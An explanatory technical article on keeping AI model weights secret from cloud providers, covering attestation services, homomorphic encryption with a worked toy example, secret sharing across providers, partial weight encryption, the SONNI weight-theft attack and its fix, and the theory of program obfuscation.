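Other companies sell the checking of attestation reports as a service. Spectro Cloud describes a joint product in which the security company Fortanix attests AI workloads and releases keys, while Spectro Cloud's software keeps the GPU servers in the state that attestation requires. This maintenance is needed because a routine driver update changes the hashes, and the key server then withholds keys from a machine even though nobody has tampered with it, until somebody approves the new values.

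Difficulty validating attestation seems to be common. In a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 84% of respondents reported it, according to the article on Rubin's encryption. In the same survey, 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it. Those figures cover all uses of the technology, and the consortium exists to promote it, so they are weak evidence of how many model owners protect their weights this way.

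An owner comparing products can look for a plain list of what the design doesn't cover, such as the one in Cohere's security documentation, because such a list is easier to check than a general promise of security.

### Protecting the weights and protecting users' data

Many of these products are advertised as protecting "models and data", but the two need different checks. The model's owner has to verify the machine before releasing the key to the weights. A user has to verify the machine before sending a question, and also know what the owner's software does with the question, because a genuine confidential virtual machine can run a program that saves every conversation for the owner.

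Conversely, a cloud company might truthfully tell users that its staff can't read their prompts and still hold the key to the weights, because it loads the model itself. The owner's protection depends on who controls the release of the key and whose software the attestation report describes. The timing and size of transfers, or the pulses that *Kraken* recorded for each generated token, can still reveal how much a customer is using a model, but they reveal very little about its weights.

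A successful attack also has different consequences for model weights than for user data. A provider that forges an attestation report for one afternoon can read what users write that afternoon, but it can't read later messages once the owner moves the service elsewhere. An afternoon is also long enough to copy the weights, and the provider keeps that copy after the service moves.

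## Can the provider run a model it cannot decrypt?

Confidential computing still decrypts the weights, inside a chip that the provider owns. Two cryptographic methods keep the model unreadable even to a provider that opens its own servers, but both are very slow. With *homomorphic encryption*, the provider calculates with encrypted weights and never gets the key. With *secure multi-party computation*, several providers each hold a piece of the model that is meaningless by itself.

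### One encrypted dot product

A neuron's weighted sum of its inputs is called a dot product. In this toy version, the owner's secret key is 123. To encrypt a weight w, the owner picks a random number a and a small error e, and calculates b, keeping only the last four digits:

- b = 123 × a + 100 × w + e

The encrypted weight, or *ciphertext*, is the pair (a, b). Suppose that the weights are 2 and 3:

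- Weight 2, with a = 31 and e = 1: b = 3,813 + 200 + 1 = 4,014
- Weight 3, with a = 58 and e = −2: b = 7,134 + 300 − 2 = 7,432

For the input (4, 5), the provider multiplies the first pair by 4 and the second by 5, then adds them. It sends the result to the owner, who subtracts 123 × a from b, adds 50,000 to make the number positive, and rounds it to the nearest hundred:

- Provider: 4 × (31, 4,014) + 5 × (58, 7,432) = (414, 53,216), which becomes (414, 3,216)
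- Owner: 3,216 − 123 × 414 = −47,706, which becomes 2,294
- Answer: 2,300 ÷ 100 = **23**, the same as 2 × 4 + 3 × 5

Anyone could break this version by trying all 10,000 possible keys. Real schemes use keys made of thousands of numbers, and their security depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, a problem that ArrowCloak's security argument also uses.

### Why deep networks are slow

The errors make the encryption secure, but they grow during computation. In the example they started at 1 and −2 and ended at −6, and a total beyond 50 would have given the wrong answer. Errors grow much faster when two encrypted numbers are multiplied together than when an encrypted number is multiplied by a known one. Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022), in *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, explain that multiplying by a known number m turns an error of size B into m × B, while multiplying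 two ciphertexts turns it into B². Starting from 10, three successive multiplications of ciphertexts would give errors of 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. The product of two ciphertexts also has three parts instead of two, and in one of the paper's settings, shrinking it back to two took six times as long as the multiplication.

The software can scale the error down after a multiplication, but only a limited number of times. It then has to *bootstrap* the ciphertext, which means running the decryption formula under encryption to get a fresh ciphertext of the same number. A language model needs many bootstraps for every prompt. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes the first GPU system to bootstrap a ciphertext in less than 10 milliseconds.

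Non-linear steps such as ReLU add to the problem because CKKS, the scheme most of these systems use, can only add, multiply and move numbers around, so it can't directly compare a number with zero. The software instead approximates these steps with polynomials, which are accurate only over a limited range of inputs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose system Themis runs Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts, show that a wider range requires a longer polynomial, and therefore more multiplications. Language models occasionally produce values far larger than the rest, and these widen the range that the polynomial must cover for every value.

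Encrypted computation also takes a lot of memory. Jayashankar and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B needs 112 TB, about 7,000 times its normal 16 GB. Their system reduces this by a factor of 100, using regular patterns in how it stores unencrypted weights. Encrypted weights look random, so the same method probably wouldn't work on them.

### Whose data is encrypted?

Most of this research encrypts only the user's input. In the example, the user would encrypt 4 and 5, and the provider would multiply them by the unencrypted numbers 2 and 3. That protects users from a server that already has the model, but not an owner who distrusts the server. Fan and colleagues state that they don't protect the weights from the server. *FHEON* (2025) treats unencrypted weights as typical because the company running the server usually owns or maintains the model. Some papers promise to keep the weights confidential,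 but this can mean confidential only from the user. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), for example, the server holds the weights unencrypted.

An owner who rents the server has to encrypt the weights. Leaving the user's input unencrypted saves little, because the first layer's output is encrypted anyway, and every later layer has to multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) gives the time for one such multiplication, of a 128 × 768 grid of encrypted values by a 768 × 768 grid of weights:

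- Unencrypted weights: 0.275 seconds
- Encrypted weights: 1.259 seconds
- Difference: **4.6 times slower**

### From digits to language models

CryptoNets, an early system from 2016, took 250 seconds to run a small digit recogniser on encrypted images. In 2025, THOR ran BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, in about ten minutes on one GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has since cut that time to 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU and less than five seconds on eight newer ones.

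Several teams have now run Llama models with seven or eight billion weights. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, accept inputs of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypt only the last 128. Slides by Park and colleagues give the fastest times, on newer GPUs. The table shows how long these systems take to process a prompt or generate one token of the answer:

| System | Model | Hardware | Time | Weights encrypted? |
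|---|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | BERT-base | One A100 | 602 s per query | No |
| You and colleagues | BERT-base | Eight H100s | 4.9 s per query | No |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366 s per 128-token prompt | No |
| You and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s per 128-token prompt | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPU | 97 s per token | No |
| Park and colleagues, paper | Llama 2 7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 33 s per token | No |
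| Park and colleagues, slides | Llama, 7–8 billion weights | Eight RTX 5090s | 15 s to the first token, then 1 s per token | Probably not |

Despite impressive progress, a 500-token answer would take more than eight minutes at the fastest speed and 13 hours at Yu and colleagues' speed. Without encryption, Llama 3 8B can produce 240 tokens per second, as in the attack on reused noise described earlier. Confidential computing slowed a similar model by only 4% to 8%.

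Existing systems also generally need the user's computer to take part after every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) removes this requirement by choosing each token under encryption. Running GPT-2 small (about 124 million weights) on one H100, the system takes 77 minutes to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token.

No one appears to have published a run of a full language model with homomorphically encrypted weights. If every step of the Llama run by You and colleagues took 4.6 times as long, the prompt would take about 99 seconds instead of 21.6. This estimate is crude because attention already multiplies encrypted values by each other and so would slow down less, while the extra memory and bootstrapping could slow other steps down more.

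### Splitting the weights between providers

Secure multi-party computation can hide a weight by splitting it into random *shares*. Suppose that the weight is 2 and that everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. The owner gives provider A the random number 60 and provider B the number 43, because 60 + 43 = 103, which becomes 2. For an input of 4:

- Provider A: 60 × 4 = 240, which becomes 38
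- Provider B: 43 × 4 = 172, which becomes 71
- Sum: 38 + 71 = 109, which becomes **8**, the same as 2 × 4

Neither provider learns anything about the weight from its own share, but together they could combine their shares to recover the whole model. The method therefore depends on the providers not colluding. Amazon and Google have some reason not to cooperate because they compete, but a hacker who broke into both could also combine the shares. The owner couldn't tell from outside that anyone had done this.

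The owner could hold one of the shares itself, which would remove the risk of collusion. But the owner would then have to do roughly as much computing as the provider, which is the work it rented servers to avoid.

The providers also have to communicate constantly. They can't add up their results after each layer, because a layer's inputs and outputs can reveal its weights. So from the second layer on, both the weights and the inputs are split into shares. Multiplying a weight by an input requires multiplying A's share of the weight by B's share of the input, and neither provider has both numbers. They have to exchange disguised data to calculate this product, and non-linear steps usually take several exchanges.

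*FuseFSS* (2026), a system that runs language models on two servers, assumes a delay of 4 milliseconds on a long-distance connection. Suppose that each of a model's 32 layers needs 20 exchanges:

- Exchanges per token: 32 × 20 = 640
- Waiting time: 640 × 4 milliseconds = **2.56 seconds per token**

This doesn't include the calculations or the time to send large amounts of data. *FuseFSS* also needs new key material for every run, much as TEESlice needs new noise. Adding providers makes collusion harder but slows the system. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small networks took less than a second with two parties and several seconds with five, even without network delay.

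Neither cryptographic method normally hides the architecture. The provider has to know which operations to run and on how many numbers, so it can work out the layers and their sizes. Rizomiliotis and colleagues say that hiding the architecture is possible in theory but takes too much computation to be practical.

### Encrypting only some of the weights

Rizomiliotis and colleagues designed a method for owners who send a model to a cloud provider or an edge device. The owner encrypts some of the weights and leaves the rest readable. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 128 outputs, encrypting every weight made the multiplications about 36 times slower than encrypting none, and encrypting 20% made them about 8 times slower.

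Rizomiliotis and colleagues tested partial encryption on an image classifier that was about 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. The attacker replaced the encrypted weights with zeros, averages or random numbers. When a tenth of the weights were encrypted, the attacker's copy was at most about 58% accurate. They conclude that an owner could reveal up to 80% of this model's weights with practically no loss of security. Their digit recogniser was much less secure. When they encrypted a random half of its weights, a copy with those weights set to zero still recognised more than 80% of the digits.

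The conclusion assumes that the attacker has too little data to train or fine-tune a model. A provider can usually get more by using the service's own answers as training data, as in the earlier attack on partly shielded models.

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) chooses the encrypted part more carefully and also tests retraining. The owner sends a partly encrypted model to a customer, who runs it on private data. The customer controls the machine, as a cloud provider would. The owner looks for a few neurons whose removal does the most damage and encrypts only those, usually in the first two layers. The customer can read the architecture and all the other weights.

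For each batch, the customer calculates the encrypted neurons' outputs under encryption and sends them to the owner, who decrypts and returns them. The customer then finishes the calculation without encryption. Classifying 5,000 digits took 190 seconds, compared with 5,647 seconds when the whole model was encrypted. The system needed about 2.5 to 5 GB of memory, while one layer of the fully encrypted version took up 151 GB.

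The table shows the results with Ren and colleagues' stronger settings. The attacker replaced the encrypted weights and retrained the model on 1,000 labelled images. The last column gives the accuracy of a new model trained on the same number of images:

| Task | Authorised use | Without the encrypted neurons | After retraining | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.1% | 82.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
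| Letters | 92.9% | 63.8% | 86.1% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs | 94.3% | 38.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

Retraining restored much of the accuracy on the first three tasks. On traffic signs, a new model did slightly better than the retrained copy, so the stolen weights gave no advantage. The protection worked best on CIFAR-10, when it covered three-quarters of the neurons in the first two layers. When it covered half of them, the retrained copy reached 83.6% accuracy.

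A provider may be able to calculate the encrypted neurons' weights without retraining, because it knows their inputs and receives their decrypted outputs. The same may be true of the weights that NNSplitter corrects inside an enclave.

An owner who has fine-tuned a public base model with LoRA could leave the public weights readable and encrypt only the small corrections that LoRA adds, much as TEESlice keeps only private slices in the enclave. But the values passing through the network would also have to stay encrypted, so this would probably take at least as long as the runs in the earlier table.

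### Stealing weights through the decryption step

Homomorphic encryption hides the numbers but doesn't prove that the provider did the right calculation. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) shows how a dishonest provider can exploit this lack of proof to steal the model. It examines a 2019 protocol that encrypts the user's data and the owner's weights with different keys. The answer is encrypted under both keys, so the owner partly decrypts it, then the user finishes the decryption and reads it.

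In the *Silver Platter* attack, the provider sends back the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted answer. The owner can't tell the difference and does its part of the decryption, so the user receives the weights. The attack needs a user who cooperates with the provider, but a cloud company could open an account itself. It can repeat the attack undetected until it has the whole model.

The owner can't inspect the decrypted answer first, because that would expose the user's data. SONNI, the repaired protocol, hides a test in the calculation instead. One ciphertext can hold many numbers in separate positions, called slots, and the owner reserves some of them:

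1. The owner adds secret test values to the user's encrypted data, shuffles the slots, and adds a matching test function to the encrypted model.
2. The provider calculates the answer and the test results together, without knowing which slots contain which.
3. The owner multiplies the results by random numbers and helps the user decrypt this disguised version. The user sends back a hash of the test results.
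4. If the hash is correct, the owner reveals the random numbers and the user can read the answer.

A provider that replaces results with weights risks overwriting a test. If d slots hold the user's data and m hold tests, the chance of stealing k weights unnoticed is at most (d ÷ (d + m))^k, apart from the negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash. With 992 data slots and 32 test slots:

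- 10 weights: 73%
- 128 weights: 1.7%
- 512 weights: about **1 in 11 million**

Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that a small model with 32,768 weights is safe with only two test slots out of 1,024. Even a provider that stole one weight at a time would have a 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of getting them all unnoticed. But each attempt would have only a 1 in 512 chance of being caught, so the provider would get 511 weights on average before it was first caught. An owner who can't accept this could use half the slots for tests, which would leave less room for the user's data.

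PrivDNN has a similar weakness, because a dishonest customer can send the owner encrypted weights to decrypt instead of the neurons' outputs. To prevent this, Ren and colleagues have the owner pass the decrypted numbers through an extra layer, whose weights the owner keeps, before returning them. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.1%. However, the layer is only a 5 × 5 filter. A customer could probably work out its 25 numbers by encrypting an image that is all zeros except for a single 1 and examining the result, then reverse the filter to recover the weights.

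### Could a program hide its own weights?

All these methods need somebody to decrypt the answer. Cryptographers have studied *program obfuscation*, which would let the provider run the model and read its answers without help, but not learn how it works. The practical tools described earlier, such as ModelObfuscator, have no proof that they keep the provider from learning this.

The strongest goal is *black-box obfuscation*, where someone who has the obfuscated program can learn only what they could learn by sending it queries. In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method can achieve this for every program.

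The proof uses a program that returns a secret code when it receives the right password. The program also accepts other programs as input, and reveals a second secret if the input program returns the right code for that password. Anyone who has a copy, however scrambled, can feed it to itself and learn the second secret. Someone who can only send queries has no copy to feed in, and would have to guess the password.

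An ordinary neural network doesn't examine programs in this way, so the theorem doesn't show that hiding a network is impossible. It rules out a method that can hide every program but leaves open whether a particular kind of program can be hidden.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which of them an obfuscated program came from. The two-neuron network in the first section and its shuffled, rescaled version are two such programs. But this guarantee doesn't necessarily hide the weights, because the obfuscated program might still reveal one of the versions, and a thief could use either.

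In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Known constructions are still far too slow to run a useful neural network.

Even perfect black-box obfuscation would leave the provider with a working program. The provider couldn't read the weights, but it could sell access to the program or use its answers to train another model. Homomorphic encryption prevents this as long as the owner keeps the key, because the provider can run the program but can't read the answers.
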